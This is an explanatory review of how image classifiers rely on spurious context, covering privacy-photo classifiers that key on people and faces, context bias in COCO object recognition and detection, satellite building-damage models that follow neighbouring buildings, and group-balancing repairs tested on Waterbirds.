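Annotators of VISPR, a dataset of 22,167 photos, chose from a list of 67 kinds of private information or marked the photo "safe". The list draws on European and American privacy law and on the rules of social networks. It includes passports, driver's licences and credit cards, but also complete faces, hair colour and age group, so a photo of a person is private by definition.

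VISPR at least labels faces and documents separately. A fourth collection, the Image Privacy Dataset (IPD), adds private photos from VISPR to PicAlert but replaces their detailed labels with the single label "private", so a network trained on it is given the same label for a passport and a selfie.

Labels can also be inconsistent within a collection. Some PicAlert photos received conflicting votes, and Stoidis and Cavallaro counted most of the doubtful ones as private. This gave them 2.7 public photos for each private one, compared with 3.3 for earlier researchers. In PrivacyAlert, similar-looking photos sometimes have different labels, and some photos of children are labelled public. A network trained on such data can only learn how the labellers tended to label photos.

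### Counting people

*Explaining models relating objects and privacy* (Xompero, Bontonou and colleagues, 2024) examines classifiers that work in two stages. First, a ready-made object detector searches the photo for 80 kinds of everyday object and outputs a count and a confidence score for each kind. A small network trained on PrivacyAlert then uses those 160 numbers to predict whether the photo is private.

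The researchers used integrated gradients to find out which numbers mattered. This method starts with an empty photo, where all 160 numbers are zero, and gradually moves them to their real values. Each number gets credit for the change it causes in the score along the way, and the credits add up to the difference between the empty photo's score and the real photo's.

They applied this to the training photos that two of their networks had correctly labelled private. In both networks, "person" was the most important object. A person detected with high confidence raised the private score, but in one network three or more people lowered it.

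The researchers then replaced the networks with two rules. One labels a photo private if the detector finds anyone in it, and the other if it finds one or two people. The published results for these rules are detailed enough to work out how the labels in the test set depend on the number of people:

| People detected | Photos | Labelled private |
|---|---|---|
| None | 782 | 41 (5%) |
| One or two | 692 | 336 (49%) |
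| Three or more | 322 | 73 (23%) |
| All | 1,796 | 450 (25%) |

A photo with at least one person is nearly eight times as likely to be labelled private as a photo without one (40% versus 5%). The invented photos showed a similar gap between those with faces and those without.

Because only a quarter of the photos are private, the researchers compared methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of private and public photos classified correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The rule for one or two people scored 74.1%, and the two trained networks scored 71.6% and 74.3%. These scores and the attributions suggest that the networks had learned little beyond the number of people.

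Xompero and colleagues add that the models mostly fail on private photos of documents with sensitive data, and on public photos with people in them, such as one of an outdoor concert. They give no figures for either kind of error.

These are the errors that the identity-card example predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that training makes a network rely on people over documents. The detector's 80 kinds of object come from COCO, a standard collection for training object detectors, and include "person", "tie" and "toothbrush" but no passport, identity card or licence plate. The network had no direct information about documents, so it could not have learned to use them. This matches the worked example with a detector that misses every document, where the presence of a face is the best evidence left. The errors come from the choice of inputs, so a different training method applied to the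 same 160 numbers would do little to fix them.

### A model that recognises scenes instead

Xompero and Cavallaro repeated the comparison with a newer detector and added a model that doesn't count people. This model uses a network already trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as a bathroom or a beach. The researchers left that network unchanged and trained only one new layer, which turns the 365 scene scores into two outputs, private and public. The new layer has 365 × 2 weights and two constants, or 732 adjustable numbers, compared with 514.6 million in GIP, one of the rival models.

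| Method, tested on PrivacyAlert | Private photos caught | Public photos let through | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private if anyone is present | 94.0% | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| Private if one or two people are present | 89.1% | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| Small network using object counts | 70.7% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| GIP | 75.8% | 66.0% | 70.9% |
| Scene model | 63.1% | 87.7% | 75.4% |

The methods have similar scores in the last column but make different errors. The rule for one or two people wrongly flags 40% of public photos, while the scene model wrongly flags 12% but misses more than a third of private ones. The rule's ordinary accuracy is 67%, lower than the 75% achieved by calling every photo public, while the scene model's is 82%.

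Counting people is a strong baseline on PrivacyAlert, but better models exist. Putting a different type of classifier on top of the same scene network raised balanced accuracy from 75% to 78.5%. A system that combined objects, scenes and users' tags reached 82.7% in its creators' own tests, which used slightly more photos.

The two rules appear to do far worse on IPD, with balanced accuracies of 28.7% and 35.1%, but these figures look wrong. The rule for one or two people reportedly caught 44.5% of the private photos and the rule for anyone at all only 30.1%, yet the second rule should flag every photo that the first one does. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are poor evidence that counting people fails on other data.

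The scene model avoids the correlation between people and privacy by relying on one between scenes and privacy. It labelled a photo of a toy toilet as private, apparently because bathrooms tend to be private. It also labelled private photos as public, including some of people at the beach or in a gym and one of a family with children around a kitchen table. The researchers note that in such cases the model lacks information that the presence of a person would have supplied. Detecting people may therefore help an app recognise private beach photos, even though it causes false alarms on concert photos.

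An earlier attempt to weaken the link between people and the private label achieved little. Some of these models start from a table of how often each object appears in private and in public photos, which ties a common object like "person" to the private class before training begins. Stoidis and Cavallaro replaced the table with a record of which objects appear together, but a combined measure of accuracy rose only from 0.744 to 0.746. Xompero and Cavallaro later found that the program had not implemented this record as intended. When they corrected it and retrained the model, it labelled every photo in PrivacyAlert public.

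### Subtracting a concept from a photo

Unlike the networks that count objects, a classifier that receives the whole image can be tested for its response to identity cards, at least indirectly. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) describes a way to do this without editing any pictures. The method, DeX (Decompose and Explain), works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pictures or text. The encoder, OmniBind, places both in the same space, so a photo of a dog should end up close to the words "a dog". The privacy classifier is a linear model trained on these embeddings, with an accuracy of 87% on PrivacyAlert and 91% on VISPR.

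For a photo that the classifier has correctly labelled private, DeX goes through five steps:

1. One model writes a detailed description of the photo, and a second condenses it into tags, such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment".
2. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags. Six tags, for example, give 41 combinations.
3. For each combination c, it embeds a text that names those tags and a neutral text along the lines of "a photo of object". It subtracts the second embedding from the first and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, e_c, that is meant to represent the concept alone.
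4. It subtracts that direction from the photo's embedding x, giving x̂ = x − e_c, and runs the classifier on x̂.
5. If the label changes to public, the combination counts as an explanation. DeX then picks three of these, favouring confident changes of label, small changes to the embedding and explanations that differ from one another.

Almost every private photo has at least one such explanation: 99.4% of those in PrivacyAlert and 92% in VISPR.

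For one example, a photo of a driver's licence, DeX gives two explanations, "license, woman, issuing agency" and "driver, photo, issuing agency". Subtracting either set changes the photo's classification to public. Baia and Cavallaro connect the first set with VISPR's labels for driver's licences, gender and partial home addresses, and the second with its label for a complete face.

The two results don't establish that the document and the face each account for the decision. DeX subtracted three tags at a time, and "issuing agency" is in both sets, so that tag may account for most of the effect. If the first subtraction removed only the licence and the second only the driver's photo, the classifier would label neither remaining image private. That would be a worrying result for a readable licence with its portrait covered, but it is far from certain that the subtractions were that precise.

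DeX is perhaps more useful for describing a whole dataset. Baia and Cavallaro sorted the explanations for all the photos into topics. They found that private content in VISPR ranged from people at events to cars, documents and smartphones, while in PrivacyAlert it was mostly nudity, sexual material and intimate moments. They caution that different settings in the sorting program might produce different topics.

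This suggests that "person" in PrivacyAlert may often stand in for "undressed person" or "couple in bed". COCO's list has no entry for nudity either, so a network that receives only object counts has to infer it from the presence of one or two people. Its reliance on people is therefore weaker evidence about portraits than it appears, and weaker still about identity cards, which seem to be rare among the collection's private photos.

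### Why an edited photo would be better evidence

Testing with a counterfactual image means covering the portrait on the licence and running the whole system again. DeX instead edits the embedding, the list of numbers the encoder produced from the original image, and there may be no real photo that would produce the edited version. The edit is also large. The average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same direction, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 50 degrees.

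The subtraction also affects concepts other than the one it names. When Baia and Cavallaro removed "baby" from a photo, its similarity to "one year old" fell too. They present this as a sign that the method works, and for related terms it is. But texts about drivers, photos and licences probably overlap in the embedding as well, which would make it harder to separate a licence from the portrait printed on it.

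A further limitation follows from the arithmetic. A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b, where w is its list of weights and b a constant, and then converts the score to a probability. After the subtraction, the score is

w · (x − e_c) + b = (w · x + b) − w · e_c

The last term doesn't contain x, so subtracting "issuing agency" lowers the score by the same amount whether the photo shows a driver's licence or a birthday cake. The photo determines which tags DeX tries and how far the score has to fall before the label changes, but each tag's effect depends only on the classifier and the text. In a real photo, the effect of covering a portrait depends on how large the portrait is and what else is visible.

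Random changes can flip the label too. Baia and Cavallaro added 200 different random vectors to each embedding and found that at least one flipped the label for 22% of photos in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR, the collection with the documents. When they counted only flips to "public" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the shares fell to 3% and 26%. Removing concepts generally produced more confident flips, which DeX favours, but random changes still confidently flipped a quarter of VISPR's private photos.

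The tags introduce their own errors. An independent tagging program confirmed only about three-quarters of the tags in the explanations. For a photo of six people around a table, the description mentioned the people but the tag list omitted them, so DeX could not test whether they affected the classification.

### When the face is part of the risk

A face is spurious for the label "identity-theft risk", but other labels could reasonably include it. A stranger can use a clear portrait to identify someone, and a person may not want a photo online for that reason. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) account for this in the four-level ranking in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*. The top level covers whatever identifies a person without further information, including recognisable faces, fingerprints and passport numbers. A full name is one level lower, because many people can share it. Age and gender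 are on the third level, and the inside of a home is on the fourth.

They turn the ranking into a score between 0 and 1, with weights of 330, 30, 5 and 1 for an attribute at each level, chosen so that one attribute outweighs everything on the levels below it. A photo whose only listed attribute is a recognisable face scores 0.711, the same as one whose only listed attribute is a passport number. A plain portrait therefore ranks above a photo of a medical letter that shows the patient's full name but no face.

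Tsaprazlis and colleagues interpret the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as supporting the ranking because it gives special protection to biometric data. Under the regulation's recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified. A holiday snapshot doesn't meet that condition just because it shows a face, although it can still be personal data.

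If an app's purpose is to warn people before they post recognisable faces, its alarms on portraits are correct, and VISPR's labels suit that purpose. Many of the apparent false alarms then aren't errors, but the missed documents still are. A readable passport number belongs at the top of the taxonomy's own scale, even if there is no face in the photo.

The labels in PrivacyAlert don't fit this defence very well either. Labellers marked 23% of photos of three or more people as private, against 49% of photos of one or two. If they had been concerned about identification, they should have marked the larger groups private at least as often, since those photos expose more faces. Faces in a crowd are often small and hard to recognise, which may account for some of the difference. But the labellers seem to have been judging whether an occasion was intimate, and a network trained on their labels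 learns to do the same.

The taxonomy also affects what software should do about a flagged photo. In the earlier example of a woman holding up her passport, neither blurring her face nor covering the passport number alone brings the score below 0.711. The photo needs both edits, but a single private score doesn't show that, whichever of the two elements the classifier relied on.

In one test, Tsaprazlis and colleagues approximated covering faces by telling Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, to treat every visible face as perfectly anonymised. They used 100 photos that all their models had confidently rated, most of them showing faces or government identity documents. Gemini still gave high scores to photos of government documents. Its scores for photos whose risk lay in the setting, such as a hospital, often dropped to almost zero unless the instructions included the full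 taxonomy.

That result is encouraging for identity cards, but it is evidence about how a model follows an instruction. The faces remained in the pictures, and the paper's main text gives no figures for the result. The paper also reports that models sometimes gave high scores to objects that only looked like credit cards. Evidently, a model can recognise a kind of document without checking whether it has any useful information that someone could read.

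### Masking only the parts that matter

The owner of an identity card may want to hide some of the information on it and show the rest. In *More than Meets the Eye* (2026), Akcay, Rao and colleagues asked 92 people how comfortable they would be sharing images with different combinations of sensitive objects. The researchers generated the images artificially so that they could add one object at a time and leave the rest almost unchanged. Participants rated their comfort from 1 (not comfortable at all) to 5 (very comfortable), and each saw images set either in a café or in an office.

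A face alone received an average of 3.1, and a piece of paper such as a form, ticket or receipt received 2.4. The researchers then added details to the paper:

| Detail added to the paper | Change in comfort, café | Change in comfort, office |
|---|---|---|
| Address | −1.22 | −0.76 |
| Signature | −1.16 | −0.85 |
| Date of birth | −0.57 | −0.73 |
| Portrait photo | −0.33 | −0.59 |
| Full name | −0.25 | −0.32 |

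The portrait mattered less than the address, signature or date of birth in both settings, and in the café its effect was too small to rule out chance. A strongly sensitive object also tended to outweigh the other objects in an image. When a box of medicine appeared next to a face, comfort in sharing the face dropped by 1.78 points in the café and 1.10 in the office, while a tattoo or a landmark made little difference.

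These participants did not treat the face as the main danger on a piece of paper. If the same held for identity cards, a classifier that attributes the risk to the portrait would not reflect the views of the people it is meant to protect. But the study didn't include identity cards, and it measured comfort rather than danger. A full name had only a small effect, perhaps because people underestimate how useful a name is to a thief. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those contacts' networks, and more than half of the participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

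People were less comfortable sharing a face in the office than in the café, and Akcay and colleagues attribute this to the professional context. But all the office images showed a man and all the café images a woman, so the difference could come from the setting or the person's gender. The figures for details added to the paper don't depend on the comparison between settings.

According to Akcay and colleagues, existing tools for blurring and masking treat all sensitive elements as equally risky. A version of VISPR made for redaction provides part of what a more selective tool would need. It distinguishes 24 kinds of sensitive object, so software can learn to find and mask each one. Such software could, for example, cover the address and signature on a card but leave the portrait visible when the owner needs to show that the card is theirs. However, a single label for the whole photo isn't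 enough to determine which parts to cover.

None of these studies measured how a privacy classifier's score changes when the portrait on a real identity card is covered and the print is left readable, or when the print is covered and the portrait is left visible. The test would need the same four versions of each photo as the worked example: nothing covered, only the portrait covered, only the print covered, and both covered. It would also need a control with a patch of the same size over an unimportant part of the picture, because a classifier may respond to the patch itself.

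The copy with only the portrait covered would be the most informative. A readable card is private whether "private" is defined by the risk of identity theft, VISPR's list or the 2026 taxonomy. If covering the portrait changed the label to public, and the control patch did not, the classifier would be wrong under all three definitions.

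## Animals and objects outside their usual setting

Photos of animals and household objects allow cleaner tests than privacy photos because people rarely disagree about the label. Snow in the background doesn't affect whether a dog is a husky, so a classifier that changes its answer with the background has made a mistake.

### A wolf classifier built to be bad

In the best-known example, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers deliberately chose 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these photos and tested it on 60 more. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

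To test whether people would notice the classifier's reliance on snow, the researchers first showed them ten predictions without any explanation. Eight were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The subjects said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of the pictures had driven the predictions. Their trust dropped substantially, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had helped people see what the classifier was doing.

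The sample was small, and the subjects had an easy case with one obvious cue. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a classifier, since the researchers planted the correlation themselves.

### Cows on beaches and cameras at new sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gives a naturally occurring example. Recognition software found and named cows on Alpine pastures, but it missed cows on a beach or named them poorly. To measure the problem, the researchers collected pictures from twenty camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. Each trap photographs the same background repeatedly, so researchers can train software on a few sites and test it on others. The software did poorly at new sites, and its performance fell more in naming animals than in finding them.

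Part of that drop may have causes other than a shortcut. A new site changes the lighting as well as the background, and *WildIng* (2026), which still uses this collection, lists night-time darkness, motion blur, plants in the way and animals too close to the lens among its difficulties. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, add that a new region can have species that were missing from the training photos, which no classifier can name, whatever part of the picture it uses. They propose using a general detector to find the animal and a classifier that learns the local species from a smaller set of labelled photos.

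### Skis without a skier

Household and sports objects also usually appear with certain other objects. In the training photos of COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surroundings such as roads, 2,180 photos show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) looked for the objects whose recognition depended most on another object that usually appears with them.

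They trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the training photos and used the other 20% to compare its scores. For an object b and a possible companion z, they calculated

bias(b, z) = (average score for b in photos with b and z) / (average score for b in photos with b but not z)

For each object, they considered only companions that appeared in at least 20% of its photos, and took the one with the highest ratio as its partner. They then kept the 20 objects with the highest ratios. The measure has a direction, so "skis" can depend on "person" without "person" depending on "skis". Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the procedure with their own network, and 18 of their 20 objects matched the original list.

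Singh and colleagues tested each object twice, once on photos that show it without its usual partner and once on photos that show both. Each test also included every photo without the object. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every photo of the object scores higher than every photo without it.

| Object | Partner | Bias | Precision without partner | Precision with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
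| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 2.8% | 91.5% |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 14.8% | 91.3% |
| Car | Road | 1.94 | 36.7% | 79.7% |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 2.25 | 44.6% | 85.0% |
| Microwave | Oven | 2.08 | 35.3% | 60.9% |
| Mean of all 20 | | | 24.5% | 66.2% |

The gap between the last two columns exaggerates the effect of the partner. Kim and colleagues count 984 test photos with skis and a person, 9 with skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a classifier ignored people, recognised half of all ski photos and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest. In the test with people, it would flag 492 ski photos and about 40 others, so 93% of its flags would be right. In the test without people, it would flag four or five ski photos and the same 40 others, so only 10% would be right. Its precision would fall only because photos of skis alone are so rare.

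The bias ratio avoids this problem because it compares average scores. A skateboard scores seven times as high on average when a person is in the photo. But the ratio comes from existing photos, in which skateboards without riders also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that they appear from a wider range of angles. In Pearl's terms, the ratio measures an association, not the effect of removing the person from a photo.

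### Training for the missing partner

Singh and colleagues tried two changes to training. Both start from the ordinary network and apply only to the 20 pairs.

The first uses class activation maps, which mark the parts of a photo that count towards a given label. A network like ResNet-50 ends with a set of grids that record where in the photo it found each feature. Adding up these grids, each multiplied by its weight for "skis", gives a map of the evidence for skis. In photos with skis and a person, the method multiplies the two maps point by point and penalises the overlap:

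loss = λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × drift + cross-entropy

The drift term penalises maps for moving away from those of the ordinary network. Without it, the network could avoid overlap by moving both maps to irrelevant parts of the picture. Kim and colleagues found that the original weight of 0.01 let the maps drift far from the objects, and they got better results with 0.1.

The second method, feature splitting, lets the network go on using the partner when there is one. The last layer of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, and the method divides them into halves x_o and x_s, with separate weights:

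score = W_o · x_o + W_s · x_s

When a training photo shows skis without a person, the method freezes W_s and replaces x_s with its recent average, so only the first half can learn what skis look like on their own. Both halves work normally for all other training photos and when the finished network classifies a photo. Because photos of skis alone are rare, they also get extra weight in the loss. This weight is the square root of the ratio of ski photos with a person to ski photos without one, √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

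The table gives the mean precision for the 20 objects, with the replication by Kim and colleagues in brackets.

| Training | Without partner | With partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% (23.9%) | 66.2% (65.0%) |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 26.4% (26.9%) | 64.9% (64.2%) |
| Feature splitting | 28.8% (28.1%) | 66.0% (64.8%) |
| Tenfold weight on objects without their partner | 30.4% (28.5%) | 60.8% (60.0%) |
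| Leaving out photos that show both | 28.4% (29.0%) | 28.7% (59.6%) |

Methods can be compared within a column because all were tested on the same photos. Feature splitting loses almost no performance on photos where the object appears with its usual partner. The simple tenfold weight does slightly better on photos of the object alone, but loses about five points on the others. The two teams' results differ widely on only one figure, how much performance drops when photos showing both objects are left out.

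Skis, skateboards and baseball gloves account for about three-quarters of the average gain from feature splitting, and precision fell for cups, clocks and remote controls shown without the objects they usually appear with. The improvement for skis, from 2.8% to 27.0%, is based on nine photos. In the replication, neither feature splitting nor the extra weight did better than ordinary training when used alone. The combined method also did not help in the replication's test on animal attributes such as "spots", where Singh and colleagues had reported a small gain.

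### Removing parts of a picture

A more direct test is to control what the model sees by removing part of a photo, as Shetty and colleagues did in 2019. But the classifier may react to whatever fills the gap.

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, offer a way around this. They cut a picture into small squares, each represented by a list of numbers called a token, and can run with some of the tokens missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of a photo's 196 tokens in turn and record how much the network's confidence in the correct label drops. They then divide the average drop for squares outside the object's box by the average drop for squares inside it. A result above 1 means that squares of the surroundings mattered more, on average, than squares of the object. The researchers found that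 training strongly affected how much a network relied on surroundings, even among networks of the same design.

Removing one square at a time can miss a companion that fills many squares. If a skier covers 40 squares, removing one leaves 39 that still show the skier. The box is only a rough guide to what is spurious, since something outside it may be good evidence for the label.

### Objects that the detector never proposes

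Object detectors draw a box around each object they report. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five current detectors by changing an object's surroundings but not its appearance.

In the main test, they took COCO photos of a single object and put the object into a different real scene with no other detectable object in it. They rated how well object and scene matched on a scale from −1 to 1, based on how often the two occur together:

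match = log[P(object, scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log P(object, scene)

For example, if 1% of photos showed a surfboard, 2% a beach and 0.5% both, the pair would score 0.61. A pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance scores 0.

The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. These increases are large partly because the detectors had missed few objects in the original photos. False alarms fell by a third or more, so the detectors mostly failed to detect the object at all instead of mistaking it for something else. Average precision stayed at 78% to 93% of its original level.

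A detector can miss an object because it draws a box in the right place but with too little confidence to report it, or because it never draws the box. To tell these cases apart, Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether any box, regardless of confidence, overlapped the object well enough. If one did both before and after the scene changed, they also compared the confidence scores.

| Match between object and new scene | Change in objects with a box | Change in confidence |
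|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Most of the loss is in the first column of figures, so lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects, as it did when the researchers tried it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the confidence figures exclude objects that lost their boxes altogether, and those are probably the objects that the new scene affected most.

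The detectors also did worse in the most typical scenes than in moderately typical ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns a narrow range of appearances for objects in typical scenes, such as the size and lighting of a car on a road, and that a pasted car rarely falls within that range. They found the same pattern, in a weaker form, in 4,952 unedited COCO photos. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes and 8% to 23% more in the most typical ones. Pasting can't explain that result, but size or crowding might, if objects in very typical scenes are smaller or closer together.

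Some of the benchmark's other tests are weaker evidence about context. Rotating an object within its own scene hurt performance more than moving it did, but rotation changes how the object looks even if its surroundings stay the same.

Adding about 11,000 edited photos to the training set of one detector, YOLO, reduced the number of objects it missed in unedited photos by 9% to 21%. The detector also produced 22% to 36% more boxes overall, so it may have missed fewer objects partly because it reported more objects in general. Average precision rose by only 1% to 3%.

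### Damaged buildings in intact streets

After a disaster, rescue services can use satellite images to find damaged buildings. Damage comes in clusters, so the state of neighbouring buildings predicts a building's own state quite well. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested whether nine models rely on the appearance of the building itself or on its surroundings.

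The models were right about 95% of the time on buildings whose neighbours had mostly the same level of damage, but they missed 32% to 50% of damaged buildings with mostly intact neighbours. Only 704 of the 53,850 test buildings were of that second kind, so these errors barely affected the overall scores. The model with the best overall score came fifth on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

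Isolated damage might simply be harder to see. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of their images and pasted them onto empty ground in other neighbourhoods, without changing a pixel of the building. They ran this test on seven of the models, leaving out floods:

- They moved damaged buildings in among intact ones. The models still called only 11% to 23% of them damaged.
- They moved intact buildings in among heavily damaged ones. The models called 73% to 87% of them damaged.
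- They removed the building and left its damaged neighbours. The models still reported damage at 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

The models' answers moved towards the neighbouring objects in both directions. The edges of a pasted building could also confuse a model, but if they were the main cause, they should push the answers in only one direction. Real models made the same error here as in the example of the face and the identity card.

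The researchers trained another model on crops that contained only the building and a four-pixel rim. The move barely affected this model because its input hardly changed. But it still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six or seven times the rate at which it missed destroyed buildings among other ruins. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different from the spread-out debris of a destroyed district.

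Guo and colleagues repeated an earlier team's experiment, in which single damaged buildings were pasted into intact scenes and a model was retrained on the results. The retrained model learned to recognise the edited images, finding 88% of the pasted buildings in the matching test, but its accuracy on real buildings that differed from their neighbours stayed at about 67%. YOLO's gains on unedited photos are more encouraging, but they are averages over all photos, so they don't show that it improved on objects in unusual places.

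### When context is real evidence

Surroundings can still be useful evidence for a classifier. A small grey blur beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, while the same blur on a kitchen floor may be the animal. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling every frequent pairing of object and background a spurious correlation. For example, when a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, the background helps to identify the species. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the photos that a classifier of cropped objects got wrong. This is strong evidence that context helps, although a classifier relying on a spurious correlation would also do well on photos from the same source as its training data.

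For some labels, the surroundings are part of the definition. The damage scale that Guo and colleagues used counts a building surrounded by water as having major damage, even if its walls are sound. Cropping out the surroundings lowered the models' combined accuracy score by 0.09 for floods and only 0.01 for other disasters. Mushrooms are less clear-cut, since a species often grows in a particular habitat. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped the photos to the mushroom, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.0%, though badly placed crops may have caused some of that loss.

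A calculation with invented numbers shows how much influence context should have. Suppose that nine in ten buildings on a ruined street are damaged, so the odds of damage are 9 to 1 before anyone looks at a particular building. If the building's picture is sharp, and intact buildings look like that 99 times as often as damaged ones, the odds become 9 to 99, or an 8% chance of damage. If the picture is blurred, and intact buildings look like that only twice as often, the odds are 9 to 2, or 82%. (Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the neighbours don't affect how a building of a given condition looks.)

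So a classifier should rely on context when the object is blurred, but not when it is clear. The full satellite models classified the moved intact buildings according to their neighbours most of the time, even though the pictures of these buildings must have been clear enough, since the building-only model classified only 4% to 5% of them as damaged.

### Combining the object with its surroundings

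Janouskova and colleagues built a system that is meant to use context only when it helps. A general detector proposes boxes, each with a score w for how much its contents look like a complete object. A classifier then labels each crop with confidence p, and the system picks the crop with the highest w × p. It compares that value with the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole photo, multiplied by the highest w, and chooses the label with the larger value. In one of their examples, a model labeled a cropped car a "plug" with 46% confidence but the whole photo a "car" with 80%, so the system answered "car". In another, the label was "tennis ball" for the whole photo (89%) and "apple" for the crop (99%), and the system correctly answered "apple".

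The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a standard image classifier. "Centre only" means cropping every photo to its middle without looking for the object.

| Test photos | Whole photo | Centre only | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals, usual background | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, rare background | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
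| ImageNet-A, photos that classifiers tend to get wrong | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

The combined system does at least as well as using the whole photo on all four sets, and better than using the object crop alone on three of them. But for animals on rare backgrounds, cropping to the centre gains five points, compared with six for cropping to the object. Much of the improvement may come from enlarging the animal, which would help even a classifier that had never used the background. On ImageNet-A, finding the object clearly matters more.

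Choosing between classifiers by confidence can fail because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be very confident. In Spawrious, an artificial set of dog pictures, each breed has one type of background in training and a different one in the test. A classifier trained on whole pictures got 37.9% of the test right, and one trained on crops of the dog got 94.3%. Combining the two gave 83.0%, so misleading backgrounds still lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with using the crop-trained classifier alone.

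Guo and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities from an existing model, the building-only model and a third model trained with the neighbourhoods swapped at random. The combined model can choose a label only if none of the three gives it a very low probability. This reduced the share of moved intact buildings labelled as damaged from 73–87% to 27–44%, with no loss of overall accuracy. Adding two ordinary models raised overall accuracy just as much but hardly helped with buildings that differed from their neighbours, so the benefit came from adding models that had been trained not to rely on the neighbourhood. For floods, the researchers leave out the two added models, a decision that depends on knowing how people defined the label.

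A similar test would work for identity documents. Someone could photograph a person holding a passport, then replace the passport with a playing card of the same size. If both pictures are sharp, the risk score for the one with the card should drop almost to that of an ordinary portrait. If both are badly blurred, a moderately high score for each is reasonable, because people who hold a small rectangle next to their face are often showing a document.

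## Repairs tested on the Waterbirds dataset

Once developers know which feature is spurious, they usually repair the classifier by changing how much each training photo counts. Researchers have compared such repairs for years on Waterbirds, a set of artificial photos in which the bird and background are always known. The best of the standard repairs raises accuracy on the worst group from about 70% to over 90%. All the standard repairs rely on at least a few photos labelled with both the bird and the background.

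### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photos and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background:

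| Training photos | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looked only at the background would be right for 4,555 of these 4,795 photos. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training for each group:

| Test photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.3% |
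| Waterbirds on water | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6% |

The average accuracy was 97.3% because researchers usually weight the four groups by their share of the training set, where only 5% of photos are mismatched. Weighting the groups equally would give an average of 85.4%.

The accuracy of standard training on the worst group depends heavily on the training settings. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% with ordinary settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the photos. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on the worst group of a separate validation set, and got 85.5%. A repair can therefore look impressive mainly because its creators compared it with a poorly tuned network.

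### Balancing the groups

If all four groups are the same size, the background no longer predicts the bird. Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways to achieve this.

Subsampling discards photos until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 photos, less than 5% of the training set. Reweighting keeps all the photos but draws each one with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group. Each photo of a waterbird on land then comes up 62 times as often as each photo of a landbird on land.

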